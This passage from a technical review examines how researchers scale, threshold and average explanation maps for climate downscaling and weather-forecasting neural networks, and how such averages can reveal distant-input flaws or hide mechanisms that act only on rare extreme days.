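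- remove all values below 0.0015;
- divide each remaining value by the sum of the map, which turns it into a share of the total;
- apply the same threshold of 0.0015 again, which now means 0.15% of the total;
- recalculate the shares so that they add up to 100% again.

The researchers average the daily maps over the training period, separately for each target location. Each day's percentages add up to 100, so the averaged percentages do too. The researchers can therefore print each variable's total share above its panel, which makes the result easy to read.

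The first threshold applies to the raw contributions, before any scaling. On a day when the prediction is close to the baseline prediction, all contributions may be tiny, and scaling would stretch them to the same range as those of a heatwave. The first threshold removes some of these tiny values before scaling. The 2023 downscaling recipe scales first, so it lacks this protection.

The second threshold removes every input with a share below 0.15%, so it can keep at most 666 of the 1,820 inputs. If all inputs had equal influence, each would have a share of 0.055%, and the threshold would remove the whole map. The threshold therefore makes the network's use of its inputs look more concentrated than it is.

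Dividing by the sum also weights days differently from dividing by the maximum. Suppose a single input has all the influence on one day, and 500 inputs share it equally on another. Dividing by the maximum gives each of these inputs a value of 1, so the second day adds 500 times as much to the total. Dividing by the sum gives both days the same total, but the single input gets 100% of it and each of the 500 inputs gets only 0.2%. The 2023 downscaling recipe therefore gives more weight to days with widespread influence, while the emulator recipe makes days with concentrated influence more prominent.

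Dividing by the maximum also makes the scale of the whole map depend on one cell. If that cell contains a noise spike, all the other values shrink, and some may fall below 0.1 and disappear.

### Raw contributions for forecasts of extreme heat

Lopez-Gomez, McGovern and colleagues (2022), in *Global extreme heat forecasting using neural weather models*, did not scale the individual days at all. Their network forecasts how far the surface temperature will depart from normal, 1 to 28 days ahead, on a global grid with cells about 200 km wide. For each forecast and each input variable, they compute the IG contributions, take the absolute values and average them over the $N$ cells of the grid:

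$$\mathrm{Att}_v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in v} |R_i|$$

They then average this number over all dates in the evaluation period, which gives one number per variable. These numbers are similar to the bars that the Spanish work derived from its ASM, except that each date counts in proportion to the size of its contributions. The researchers computed this average for summer days over land from 2015 to 2019, both in general and as a composite for extreme heat, which they defined as more than two standard deviations above normal.

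They also used an unusual baseline. They drew a straight line between two inputs, one made of the lowest values of all variables in the evaluation data and the other of the highest, and took the point on it where the network's forecast was closest to normal temperature. The contributions therefore explain a departure from a normal forecast. But the baseline may be a state of the atmosphere that never occurs, because all variables move from low to high together along the line.

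Because the researchers kept the raw sizes, they could see that total attribution declined as the forecasts reached further ahead. They relate this decline to the loss of predictive information, which brings longer forecasts closer to normal temperatures and leaves a smaller departure to explain. Percentages would have hidden the decline because they add up to 100 for every forecast.

### Why the order of steps matters

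A small example shows how much the order of steps can matter. Three inputs, A, B and C, have raw contributions of 4, −2 and 0.3 on one day, which could be stormy, and 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5 on a second, quieter day.

Under the 2023 downscaling recipe, the first day becomes (1, 0.5, 0.075) after scaling, and the cut sets C's 0.075 to zero. The second day becomes (0.8, 0.2, 1). The two days average (0.9, 0.35, 0.5), so C ranks second. Averaging the raw absolute values first gives (2.2, 1.05, 0.4). Dividing by the largest value then gives about (1, 0.48, 0.18), so C ranks last.

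| Procedure | A | B | C | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale each day by its maximum, cut below 0.1, average | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.50 | C |
| Turn each day into percentages, average | 52% | 21% | 27% | C |
| Average absolute values, then scale | 1 | 0.48 | 0.18 | B |
| Take the root mean square, then scale | 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | B |
| Average signed values, take the absolute value, then scale | 1 | 0.43 | 0.05 | B |

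The ranking depends on whether the researcher scales before or after averaging. Scaling first gives both days equal weight, so C ranks higher because it is the strongest input on the quiet day, even though it contributed only 0.5 that day. If the researcher averages first, the stormy day dominates because its contributions are several times larger.

Both rankings are valid because they measure different things. The first measures how important an input is on a typical day, relative to the other inputs that day. This suits a researcher checking whether a network generally relies on sensible inputs. The second measures how much an input contributed over the whole period, which is more relevant to someone interested in total rainfall or large departures from normal.

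Some climate researchers scale the maps before averaging them, and others do so afterwards. *Understanding Perturbed Parameter Ensemble Sensitivities Using A Contrastive Learning Approach* (2026) compares climate model simulations with each other and with observations. The researchers divide each IG map by its largest absolute value and then average over all simulations and months. *CNN-based forecasting of early winter NAO using sea surface temperature* (2026) describes a network that predicts the North Atlantic Oscillation, a seesaw in air pressure between Iceland and the Azores that affects European winters. The researchers multiply the absolute gradient by the absolute input, which is the same as input times gradient without the sign. They average these maps over several years and then standardise the result so that they can compare different models.

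Scaling each day's map to a maximum of 1 before averaging discards the size of the event. A day with 120 mm of rain has no more influence on the final map than a day with 2 mm. Averaging the raw values avoids this, but a few days with very large contributions can then dominate the map.

### Weak influences and timing

The cut at 0.1 removes weak influences, however regular they are. Suppose the pressure in one cell has a scaled value of 0.09 every day for ten years. It never passes the cut, so its final value is zero. A cell with a value of 0.12 on every second day and zero on the others gets a final value of 0.06, although its average influence is smaller than the first cell's. Weak cells can also matter together. If 200 neighbouring cells each have a value of 0.09, their sum is 18 times the largest single value, but none of them appears on the map. This could happen with sea-level pressure,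 which varies smoothly over large areas, so a network can rely a little on each of many cells.

Applying the threshold only after averaging would be less likely to remove influences that are weak but regular, though the average would then include the noise. Researchers could instead publish the map with and without the threshold, which would show how much of the pattern depends on it.

Averaging also discards the order of the days, so the combined map doesn't show when the network used an input. It also doesn't show which inputs the network used together. For example, humidity and wind could both average 0.5 whether the network used both moderately every day or used humidity alone on half of the days and wind alone on the other half. The average can hide a mechanism that acts on only a few days.

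A measure of variation can restore some of this information. The researchers who forecast the North Atlantic Oscillation tested each grid point with a one-sided t-test, which compares the mean attribution $\bar{a}$ with a threshold $c$:

$$t = \frac{\bar{a} - c}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the attribution across the $n$ years. They used the 90th percentile of the averaged map as the threshold, so a point has to stand out from most of the ocean. A point whose high mean comes from a single exceptional year has a large $s$ and usually fails the test. The test therefore identifies regions that influence the forecast consistently, but it screens out regions that matter a great deal in only one year.

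## What period-averaged maps have shown about whole models

Period-averaged maps are most useful for telling apart networks that reproduce past weather about equally well. So far they have mainly revealed one kind of flaw, in which a network predicts a place's temperature or rain from weather far away. Researchers have found this flaw in networks for North America, the Alps and Catalonia. There is good evidence that it exists, but weaker evidence that it spoils climate projections.

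### Similar errors, different maps

In the 2022 workshop study of North America, González-Abad and colleagues trained two networks to estimate each day's temperature over land on a half-degree grid, with cells roughly 50 km wide. Both networks used the same input, 20 coarse fields a day (five variables at four heights) on a two-degree grid from ERA-Interim, the predecessor of the ERA5 reanalysis. The training data covered 1980 to 2002, and the test data covered 2003 to 2008.

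The smaller network, CNN10, has the same layout as DeepESD. Three convolutional layers combine each cell with its immediate neighbours, and a final dense layer connects every output location to every cell of the resulting map. The larger network is a U-Net, which has no dense layer. It shrinks the map in steps, enlarges it again and passes details directly from the first half of the network to the second. On the test years, the root mean square error, a measure of the typical daily error, was 1.38 °C for the U-Net and 1.45 °C for CNN10.

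The researchers made the maps with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back to the input. For one grid point in the far north and one in the far south, they divided each map by its largest value and averaged the maps of all December days in the test period. For both points, the U-Net's influential inputs lay close to the point. CNN10's map for the southern point spread well beyond the surrounding area, in a pattern with no physical explanation.

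Noise is an unlikely cause of this difference. Deeper networks tend to have noisier gradients, so noise should have made the U-Net's map more scattered than CNN10's. Two other explanation methods, SmoothGrad and LRP, also gave similar maps for CNN10, although LRP produced nothing interpretable for the U-Net.

The researchers suspected that the south counted for too little during training. Temperature varies much less there, as the figures for the continent's climate regions show:

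| Region | Standard deviation of daily temperature (°C) | U-Net error (°C) | CNN10 error (°C) | CNN10 error after training on standardised temperatures (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far north-east | 14.5 | 1.39 | 1.49 | 1.83 |
| Far north-west | 13.1 | 1.72 | 1.75 | 2.01 |
| Centre | 10.8 | 1.08 | 1.22 | 1.43 |
| East | 10.2 | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| West | 8.8 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| Northern Central America | 5.9 | 1.07 | 1.24 | 1.20 |
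| Whole domain | – | 1.38 | 1.45 | 1.68 |

Both networks were trained to minimise the squared error in degrees. An error of a tenth of a standard deviation therefore adds about six times as much to the loss in the far north-east as in northern Central America (mostly Mexico), so better predictions for Mexico would have reduced the loss only slightly. CNN10's error there is small in degrees but equals 21% of the local standard deviation, compared with 10% in the far north-east.

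To test the idea, the researchers retrained CNN10 on standardised temperatures, which give every region the same weight. The map for the southern point became local, which supports their explanation of the distant influence. But the error rose in every region except northern Central America, where it fell only from 1.24 to 1.20 °C. The retrained network was less accurate overall despite its more sensible map, so a local map does not guarantee skill.

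### Projections that differed from the climate model

*Using Explainability to Inform Statistical Downscaling Based on Deep Learning* extended the comparison to a future climate. The same three researchers trained a U-Net, DeepESD and PAN (another convolutional network with dense layers) to downscale daily temperature over CORDEX's North American domain. The three networks scored almost equally on held-out years, so ordinary validation gave little reason to prefer one.

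The researchers then ran the networks on a GCM's simulation of 2071 to 2100. In some southern regions, the temperatures from DeepESD and PAN differed from the GCM's by more than 2 °C, while the U-Net's stayed closer. That is a large gap for a 30-year projection, because daily errors of one or two degrees mostly cancel over so many years, leaving the persistent ones.

The researchers found a possible cause using two diagnostics, the ASM, which maps influential inputs, and the SDM, which maps their distances. Both showed that DeepESD and PAN relied on distant inputs, most of all in August. The researchers concluded that explanation methods can find structural problems that standard evaluation misses.

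They saw the flaw in separate averages of the August and December maps. Averaging the whole year into one map would have mixed August with months in which the networks relied more on nearby inputs. The distant influence would probably still have been visible, but fainter, and the map would not have shown that it depended on the season.

The workshop study found no such dependence. Its averages over winter days, summer days, single months and the whole test period all looked much alike. The results may differ because the later study used a different explanation method, Integrated Gradients (IG), or because the workshop study showed maps for only two grid points. A stronger effect in August would at least fit the researchers' account, because summer temperatures generally vary less from day to day than winter ones and so also count for little in the squared error.

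### How a dense layer lets in distant weather

The researchers blame the dense layers, combined with the low weight of regions where temperature varies little. After three convolutional layers with filters three cells wide, each value depends on at most 7 by 7 input cells, but the dense layer removes that limit. For a point in Mexico, it has separate weights for every cell of the continent, and training does not penalize using a cell over Hudson Bay more than using the cell over that point.

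In CNN10, each output location has well over 10,000 such weights, but the training period has only about 8,400 days. Many different sets of weights can therefore fit the training data about equally well, and some of them rely on distant cells. Those cells contain useful information because nearly all of North America warms in spring and cools in autumn. Relying on them does no harm as long as temperatures there and at the output location keep rising and falling together as they did in training. But if Canada then warms faster than Mexico, a network that partly bases its predictions for Mexico on Canada's temperature could predict temperatures in Mexico that are too high.

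A U-Net could make the same mistake. The workshop version shrinks the map four times, so a value in its narrowest layer can depend on most of the continent. The direct connections between its two halves make local detail easy to use, but they don't prevent distant areas from affecting the output.

González-Abad and Gutiérrez, in *Are Deep Learning Methods Suitable for Downscaling Global Climate Projections?* (2024), describe dense layers as the part of the network that adapts the downscaling to each location, because they give each output its own weights. A convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere, which makes it harder to treat a valley differently from the ridge beside it. Removing the dense layer could therefore remove some local detail along with the distant influence.

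The Spanish national network keeps the dense layer but makes it smaller. For temperature, the original DeepESD design has ten filters in the last convolutional layer, while González-Abad and colleagues use one. This reduces the network from about 284 million weights to 28 million, or from nearly 13,000 per grid point to about 1,300. The training period has about 11,300 days, so each grid point now has far fewer weights than training days. They justify the change by citing the risk of spurious relationships described in the North American study.

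### Whether the distant inputs caused the gap

The GCM is an imperfect reference because its temperatures can be several degrees off along coasts and in mountains, and downscaling is meant to improve on it. It is a better reference for the average of a large region than for a single valley, and the U-Net's agreement with it seems to support the researchers' interpretation. But a network that mostly reproduces the coarse temperature above each location would also agree with the GCM, including where the GCM is wrong.

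The later work on Spain shows that a gap between the networks' projected changes and the GCM's need not count as an error. The two diverged for the coldest night of the year, but González-Abad and colleagues still judged the temperature projections plausible. In the North American study, the researchers had another reason to suspect an error, because their maps showed distant influence. Their argument is partly circular, since they use the gap as evidence that the distant influence does harm, and the distant influence as part of the evidence that the gap is an error. Treating a regional model's simulation of the future as the truth, as the CORDEX benchmark did, would avoid this circularity.

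The study also did not test the link by changing anything inside the networks. The U-Net differs from DeepESD and PAN in depth, number of weights and overall design, as well as in how local its maps are, and any of these differences could affect how it behaves in a warmer climate. The closest test is the workshop experiment with standardised temperatures, which did make the map local, but it covered only 1980 to 2008, so it could not show whether a more local map leads to a better projection.

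A simple, direct test would be to run DeepESD on the fields for 2071 to 2100 with the distant cells replaced by their averages from the training period. If the gap in the south closed, distant inputs would be the likely cause. The artificial boundary between old and new weather might disturb the network, so IG could provide a second check, with the average past day as its baseline and the average future day as its input. Its values would divide the difference between the two predictions among the input cells and show how much comes from the distant ones.

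Researchers can also check a network's output for signs that it works for the wrong reasons, without using an explanation map. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) tested eight neural networks that imitate the global atmosphere, driven only by observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. The best captured warming over land about as well as physics-based models. Yet most of the eight cooled the stratosphere although nothing in their inputs could have caused it, and one reproduced a regular cycle of stratospheric winds only in the years it had trained on. These tests reveal inconsistent behaviour but not which inputs produce it, so they complement averaged maps.

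### Networks whose inputs and outputs do not match

The Alpine study by Baño-Medina and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. All its networks had the DeepESD architecture and learned to reproduce daily temperature from the regional model ALADIN63 on a grid of about 12 km, but their inputs differed. One set received coarse fields averaged from ALADIN63's own output, and the other received fields from the GCM that had driven ALADIN63. The researchers repeated this for three GCMs (NorESM, CNRM and MPI), training on 1996–2005 and 2090–2099 and testing on 2041–2050.

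The two sources can disagree because a regional model develops its own weather inside its area. On a given day, the GCM might have a cold front over Lyon while ALADIN63 has it over Milan. A network with GCM inputs then has to predict ALADIN63's temperatures from a map with the front in the wrong place. When the researchers measured this mismatch, nearly all the GCM's fields correlated less well with ALADIN63's surface temperature than ALADIN63's own coarsened fields did.

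The networks' typical error in the test period was about 1 °C with the coarsened fields as input and 2 to 3 °C with GCM fields. With the coarsened fields, their yearly values correlated with ALADIN63's at above 0.9 throughout the area. With GCM fields, the correlation fell to 0.7 south of the mountains. The networks with GCM inputs had small annual biases, partly because larger winter and summer biases of opposite sign cancelled out.

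The researchers showed the averaged maps for winter temperature at a place near the Alps and another in Poland. For the networks with coarsened inputs, influence was concentrated around each place, and the maps looked much the same whichever GCM had driven ALADIN63. For the networks with GCM inputs, influence was scattered or misplaced and changed from one GCM to the next. The NorESM maps were the hardest to interpret, while the CNRM maps were closer to the local pattern.

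They also correlated the maps for humidity at four places across the three GCMs. With coarsened inputs, maps for the same place were similar across GCMs, but maps for different places were not. A sound emulator should behave this way, because the physics of a place does not depend on which GCM supplied the weather at the edges. With GCM inputs, most correlations were medium or low, both for the same place and between different places. This check is more objective than judging whether a single map looks reasonable, because it tests whether separately trained networks learn the same relationship.

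Baño-Medina and colleagues attribute the scattered maps to the mismatch between inputs and output. When the weather above a place is a poor guide to its temperature, a network is more likely to learn useful correlations elsewhere in the area. This explanation is better supported than the one for North America because all the networks had the same layout. The same dense layer gave local maps when the inputs matched the output, so a dense layer doesn't always lead to distant influence.

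The sensible maps brought only a limited benefit in use. An emulator is meant to cover simulations that the regional model has not run. Coarsened regional fields do not exist for those simulations, so the networks trained on such fields have to run on GCM fields instead. When the researchers tried this, these networks' typical error rose to slightly more than that of the networks trained on GCM fields. After the researchers corrected the GCM's average biases, the networks trained on coarsened fields had smaller systematic errors overall. Neither set of networks could reliably imitate ALADIN63 driven by a GCM absent from training.

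Earlier studies had relied on ordinary scores to recommend GCM inputs, and Baño-Medina and colleagues used the maps to argue against that. Their results support the narrower claim that an averaged map can show which network has learned the more stable relationship, though the projection can still fail if the inputs are biased.

### How later work uses and criticises averaged maps

After the 2022 and 2023 studies of North America and the Alps, the 2026 work on Spain applied the ASM to a different problem, training on short records. González-Abad and colleagues had only ten years of training data, 2009 to 2018, from rain gauges in Catalonia. They trained one network on these data alone and started two others with the convolutional layers of the national network, keeping those layers fixed in one and continuing to adjust them in the other. All three underestimated the heaviest rain to a similar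 degree, but the two that started from the national network tended to have slightly lower errors.

The three networks differed much more in their ASMs. Only the network trained on the gauges alone weighted the predictors very differently from the national network. This comparison used one number per variable, which leaves out the spatial detail that had exposed the flaw in North America, so the averaged maps for individual places are more revealing. For Sabadell airport, near Barcelona, the network trained on the gauges alone relied more on conditions over central Spain, while the other two stayed closer to the national network's pattern and kept the expected link to the Mediterranean.

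In the maps for gauges more than 150 km inland, the influence of the north–south wind shifted towards the Bay of Biscay in the national network and the two networks that started from it. The researchers regard this shift as a real feature of inland rain. The network trained from scratch did not show it, and its map for the west–east wind extended into western France, which has no direct physical link to daily rain in Catalonia.

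The researchers also trained each type of network ten times from different random starting weights and compared the projected changes in the year's heaviest daily rain. The networks trained from scratch disagreed most, and those with fixed layers hardly disagreed. This links the less plausible maps to less stable projections without using the GCM as a reference. But networks that share the same fixed layers are bound to agree somewhat, and they would also share any mistake in those layers.

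For maximum temperature, air temperature was the most influential variable in the North American work, and the researchers considered this physically sensible. In Spain, the ASM showed nearly all the influence coming from sea-level pressure and only a little from air temperature. The researchers found this sensible too, because pressure patterns largely control how hot the days get, and they cite a study that reproduced Europe's daily temperature variations from pressure alone. Both explanations may be right, but if meteorologists can explain either result afterwards, the ranking of variables is a weak test of a network.

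The Spanish ASM also measures sensitivity. Even where its value for air temperature is low, global warming could still change the network's output substantially, because a small sensitivity multiplied by a large rise in temperature can give a large change.

An anonymous referee raised a related objection in *Comments on “Pre-training for Deep Statistical Climate Downscaling”*, a review of an earlier version of the Spanish work. The referee called the interpretation of the ASM "preliminary" because it ranked large-scale predictors without showing that the network had captured how mountains, elevation and the coast affect local weather. They recommended rejecting that version and asked for separate maps by type of location and comparisons for individual extreme events. The published paper includes maps for coastal and inland gauges and maps of individual days of extreme rain, but it does not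 use the SDM, which would have suited the comparison for Catalonia.

### Why averages suit flaws that act on most days

In the North American networks, the suspected flaw is in the dense layer, whose weights stay the same every day while the weather changes the values that reach it. A large weight on a distant cell therefore affects most days' maps to some degree, so its effect still appears in the averaged maps. A mismatch between inputs and outputs, as in the Alps, also affects the whole training period.

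Suppose that in a flawed network, distant cells account for 30% of the total influence on nine days out of ten and for none on the tenth. Their average share is 27%. If the average for a sound network is 5%, the difference is obvious. A researcher who looked at only one day would miss the flaw one time in ten. A single day's map could also make a sound network look faulty, because the network may rightly use more distant inputs when strong winds bring air from far away.

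Averaging also makes the comparison precise. If the distant share varies by 15 percentage points from day to day, its average over six Augusts (186 days) has a standard error of about 1 point. Because weather persists for several days, those 186 days may contain only as much information as 40 independent ones, which would raise the standard error to about 2.4 points. That is still precise enough to rank networks whose test errors differ by less than a tenth of a degree.

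The comparison works best when researchers know in advance where the influence should lie, as they do for daily temperature. Rain can depend on moisture from farther away, from a direction that changes with the wind. An averaged map for rain that shows influence over a broad area may therefore reflect either a flaw in the network or a sound network's response to many kinds of weather.

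## How averaging hides mechanisms that act on few days

A rare-day mechanism is a relationship between input and output that a network uses on only a small share of days. A downscaling network might not use humidity off the Catalan coast on most days but depend on it heavily when a storm draws that moist air inland. Those days may bring floods, but they have little effect on a map averaged over ten years.

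### How far a few days can move an average

Let $p$ be the share of days on which the network uses the rare mechanism. Let $O_i$ be the mean value of input $i$ in the daily maps of ordinary days, and $R_i$ its mean value on the rare days. The average over the whole period is then

$$\bar{S}_i = (1-p)\,O_i + p\,R_i$$

Subtracting $O_i$ from both sides gives the amount by which the rare days shift the average:

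$$\bar{S}_i - O_i = p\,(R_i - O_i)$$

The 2023 downscaling recipe divides each day's map by its largest value, so every value lies between 0 and 1. The difference $R_i - O_i$ therefore cannot exceed 1 in size, and the rare days can shift the average by at most $p$, their share of all days. For days above the 98th percentile of rainfall, this limit is 0.02.

Suppose that humidity off the coast has a value of 0.8 in the daily maps on 2% of days and 0.05 on all others. Its average is 0.016 + 0.049 = 0.065. Pressure west of Portugal has a value of 0.1 every day, so it ranks above humidity in the average, although humidity is eight times as influential on the days of heavy rain. The recipe also removes daily values below 0.1, which deletes humidity's 0.05 on ordinary days and lowers its average to 0.016. For humidity to match pressure, the days with a value of 0.8 would have to make up about 7%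 of all days without the cut and 12.5% with it, or roughly 24 and 46 days a year.

A reader also cannot recover the rare-day mean from the average. If humidity averages 0.065 and $p$ is 0.02, its ordinary-day mean must lie between 0.046 and 0.066, but its rare-day mean could be anything from 0 to 1. Only a very low average rules out a strong effect on rare days, because $O_i$ cannot be negative and $R_i$ is therefore at most $\bar{S}_i / p$. With the same $p$, an average of 0.005 would limit the rare-day mean to 0.25.

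The ASM dilutes rare mechanisms further because it sums the maps over all target locations as well as all days. If the network uses a mechanism on 2% of days and at 5% of locations, the mechanism affects only one in 1,000 of the summed maps and can shift the average by at most 0.001.

### Giving every day the same weight

Without the daily scaling, days with large contributions count for more. If the raw contributions on the rare days are $k$ times as large as on ordinary days, the rare days supply this share of the average:

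$$\frac{pk}{pk + (1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.02$ and $k = 20$, the share is 0.4 / 1.38, or about 29%, compared with 2% after scaling. A factor of 20 is plausible for rain because Integrated Gradients (IG) divides up the difference between the day's prediction and the baseline prediction. If the baseline gives almost no rain, IG has about 20 times as much to attribute on a day with 40 mm as on a day with 2 mm. With these weights, humidity in the example averages 0.27 and pressure still averages 0.10, so humidity now ranks above pressure.

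Without scaling, though, different networks are harder to compare, which is partly why *Using Explainability to Inform Statistical Downscaling Based on Deep Learning* scales the maps. Raw values would also give more weight to places where the weather varies most. In North America, northern locations would dominate a raw ASM, and the suspicious reliance on distant inputs in the south would have been harder to see.

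Raw averages also effectively depend on fewer days. In a ten-year test period, 73 days with a weight of 20 and about 3,580 days with a weight of 1 give an average about as noisy as one over 770 equally weighted days. Days close to the baseline contribute very little, which makes it hard to learn from the average how the network recognises a dry spell.

Dropping the scaling may not help if the maps show plain gradients, as in the 2026 work on Spain. A gradient is not necessarily larger on a day of heavy rain, and it may be smaller if the network's response levels off at high humidity.

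A researcher who has computed all the daily maps can also summarise them by the standard deviation of each input's daily values, which is more sensitive to rare days than the mean is. If the values are constant within the rare days and within the other days, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,|R_i - O_i|$. For $p = 0.02$ this can reach 0.14, seven times the largest possible shift in the mean. The 99th percentile of the daily values is simpler still, and directly shows how strongly the network uses an input on the days when that input matters most.

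| Summary of the daily maps | Humidity (0.8 on 2% of days, 0.05 otherwise) | Pressure (0.1 every day) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of scaled maps | 0.065 | 0.10 |
| Mean of scaled maps after the cut at 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.10 |
| Mean weighted by raw size ($k = 20$) | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of scaled maps | 0.105 | 0 |
| 99th percentile of scaled maps | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Both summaries also pick up noise. A cell with random spikes on 2% of days looks the same as a cell the network uses only in storms, so a high value is a reason to check whether those days have similar weather.

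### Effects of opposite sign

When researchers average contributions with their signs, rare and ordinary effects can cancel. Suppose that warm air slightly lowers a network's predicted rain on most days, because warm days at that place are usually dry, but strongly raises it in summer thunderstorms. If its contribution is −0.1 on 98% of days and +0.8 on 2%, the signed average is −0.082. A reader of the averaged map could conclude that warm air reduces predicted rain, even though it increases it in the storms. If the ordinary contribution were −0.016, the average would be close to zero and the map would show almost no effect.

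Taking absolute values before averaging gives 0.114 and prevents the cancellation, but it also hides the fact that the effect reverses. Averaging the positive and negative contributions separately gives +0.016 and −0.098, which at least shows that both exist. The positive part is still small because the same limit $p$ applies to it.

Researchers also lose information when they combine explanations of several outputs. In the Lorenz-63 test, Higgs and colleagues added up the absolute explanations of the three forecast variables. In the sum, $y$ was the most important input, but the separate SHAP maps showed that $y$ mattered largely because it affected the forecast of $z$. A sum over thousands of grid points in Spain could similarly hide that an input matters only for one stretch of coast.

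### Weather systems that move

Averaging can also hide a mechanism that the network uses every day, if the weather feature behind it moves. For example, a network might always rely on the nearest storm. Each day's map has a value of 1 in the five cells around the storm and 0 elsewhere, and over the years the storms are spread evenly along a track of 100 cells. The average map then has a value of 0.05 in every cell of the track, which makes a faint band 20 times as long as the patch on any single day. A fixed region with a value of 0.2 every day would look four times as important as the track.

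Averaging can remove even more from signed maps. If a network responds positively to low pressure on one side of a storm and negatively on the other, the positive area on one day can overlap the negative area on another. The two may then cancel in the average, and the band may vanish. The study of cyclones and Norwegian rain avoided such problems by comparing each map with the position of a tracked storm.

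Climate scientists met this problem in ordinary weather data long before they had explanation maps. In *On the use of composite analyses to form physical hypotheses*, Boschat, Simmonds and colleagues (2016) averaged sea surface temperatures over the first days of 25 summer heatwaves in Perth, Australia, between 1979 and 2014. The composite showed a clear pattern in the South Indian Ocean, with unusually cold water south-east of southern Africa and unusually warm water off western Australia.

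They then measured how closely each summer day's sea temperatures resembled the composite. Across the whole Southern Hemisphere and the northern tropics, most heatwave days had a pattern correlation of only 0 to 0.3 with it, so the composite described few of the heatwave days it averaged. Within the South Indian Ocean the resemblance was better, and heatwaves were more likely on days that resembled the composite closely. But even at the levels of resemblance where heatwaves were most likely, they occurred on fewer than 7% of days.

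A composite of explanation maps can fail in the same two ways as Boschat and colleagues' averages of sea temperature. It may look unlike the maps it averages, and its pattern may be just as common on other days. A researcher can check for the first problem by correlating the composite with each extreme day's map, and for the second by correlating it with the maps of ordinary days.

### A composite that recovered a known pattern

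Averaging works much better when events share a structure and researchers group them sensibly. Toms, Kashinath and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Reliability of Interpretable Neural Networks in Geoscience*, used the Madden-Julian Oscillation as a test case. This is a large area of tropical cloud and rain that forms over the Indian Ocean and moves east towards the Pacific over 30 to 60 days. Meteorologists divide its cycle into eight phases and already know the typical cloud pattern of each.

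The researchers trained networks to identify the oscillation's phase from daily tropical maps of 16 variables. These were the heat radiation escaping to space, which indicates cloud cover, and wind, temperature, moisture and the height of pressure surfaces at three levels. They trained a separate network for each week of the year, using only days on which the oscillation was active. The network for early January identified the exact phase on 74% of the validation days and came within one phase on 92%. Throughout the year, the networks were nearly twice as accurate as linear regression.

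The researchers then used LRP to explain individual days, and showed maps for four days in phase 7 that the network had classified correctly. In all four, the relevance lay mainly over the islands between the Indian and Pacific Oceans, especially in the east, consistent with earlier research on this phase. But its position and shape differed from event to event. When the researchers averaged the LRP maps of all days in each phase, the known structure appeared for both winter and summer.

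A second method, backward optimization, agreed well with the composites. It starts with a blank input map and adjusts it until the network is as confident as possible that the map shows a given phase. Toms and colleagues had warned in their earlier introduction to LRP that if several weather patterns lead to the same outcome, the optimized map may blend them into one. This can happen even though the method does not average any days.

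Toms, Kashinath and colleagues concluded that the networks' averaged maps closely resembled those from linear methods, and that the networks did better because they handled what was unique about each event. If they are right, averaging removed what made the networks better than regression.

The evidence for this conclusion is not very strong. LRP measures contributions, which vary from day to day even in a linear model because they depend on the input as well as the weights. Different maps for different events therefore don't prove that the network used different rules. The comparison with regression is also open to doubt. The eight phases come from an index that is a linear projection of the radiation maps, which were among the inputs. A linear classifier should in principle be able to separate eight equal slices of a circle, so the regression's poor score may be partly due to poor training.

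The grouping was essential because the oscillation moves east, so areas with extra cloud in one phase have less cloud in another. Averaging all phases together would have blurred the pattern. The networks' use of the variables also changed with the seasons. For example, the west–east wind at about 1.5 km was most relevant in the northern summer, while the same wind at about 12 km was most relevant in spring and autumn. A single map for the year would have hidden this difference.

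### Rare, large effects in other models

The problem is familiar outside climate science. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced a fast way to compute exact SHAP values for models made of decision trees. One example model predicted the risk of death for 14,407 people from 79 features such as age, sex and medical test results. The usual bar chart shows the average size of each feature's SHAP values across all the people.

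Such a bar combines the size of an effect with the number of people it applies to. A test result that greatly raises the risk for one person in 100 can have the same bar as one that slightly changes everybody's risk. Lundberg and colleagues therefore plotted one dot per person for each feature. Many medical tests had long tails of dots towards higher risk, so features with low average importance could matter greatly for particular people. The rare effects always raised the risk of death, which the researchers interpret as a sign that there are many ways to die unusually early but few ways to live unusually long.

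They also tested whether an average would reveal a fault in a model that predicted the length of hospital operations. They swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The change wasn't visible in the model's overall error, but a plot of how much one room's label contributed to the error showed clearly when it began. The same kind of plot led them to a real fault they hadn't known about, a temporary problem in the medical records that affected only some procedures.

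Statisticians call the general problem aggregation bias. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, trace it mainly to interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. In their example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals, the hour of the day affects rentals differently on working days and on days off, so one average curve represents many days badly. *REPID* (2022) likewise says that average explanations in general are often not valid for many individual cases.

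Herbinger and colleagues address this problem by splitting the data into groups within which an input has a similar effect and drawing one curve for each group. A procedure like a decision tree finds the groups automatically. *Effector* (2024), a software package, adds a heterogeneity score that measures how much variation each average curve hides, and uses it to decide whether a split is worthwhile. A climate researcher could do something similar with explanation maps, for example by splitting the days according to wind direction.

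These methods do not solve the problem for very rare days. If a procedure measures heterogeneity by variance, separating a group that makes up a fraction $p$ of the days reduces the variance by $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference between the groups. A group of 2% with a difference of 0.75 gives a reduction of 0.011, while a group of 30% with a difference of 0.3 gives 0.019. The procedure would therefore split off the larger group first, although its maps differ much less. The methods also work best with a moderate number of inputs, and a downscaling network can have thousands.

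The medical and bicycle examples show that averages can hide large effects in trained models. They do not show that a climate network has such effects, because the examples use tree models, which divide their data into separate cases by design.

### Extremes as larger versions of ordinary days

There may be no rare mechanism for averaging to hide. A network might use the same inputs in the same way for a flood as for an ordinary rainy day, only with larger values. In that case $R_i$ equals $O_i$ after scaling, the shift $p(R_i - O_i)$ is zero, and the averaged map describes the extreme days as well as any others. But the shift is tiny even when a rare mechanism exists, so the averaged map looks almost the same either way.

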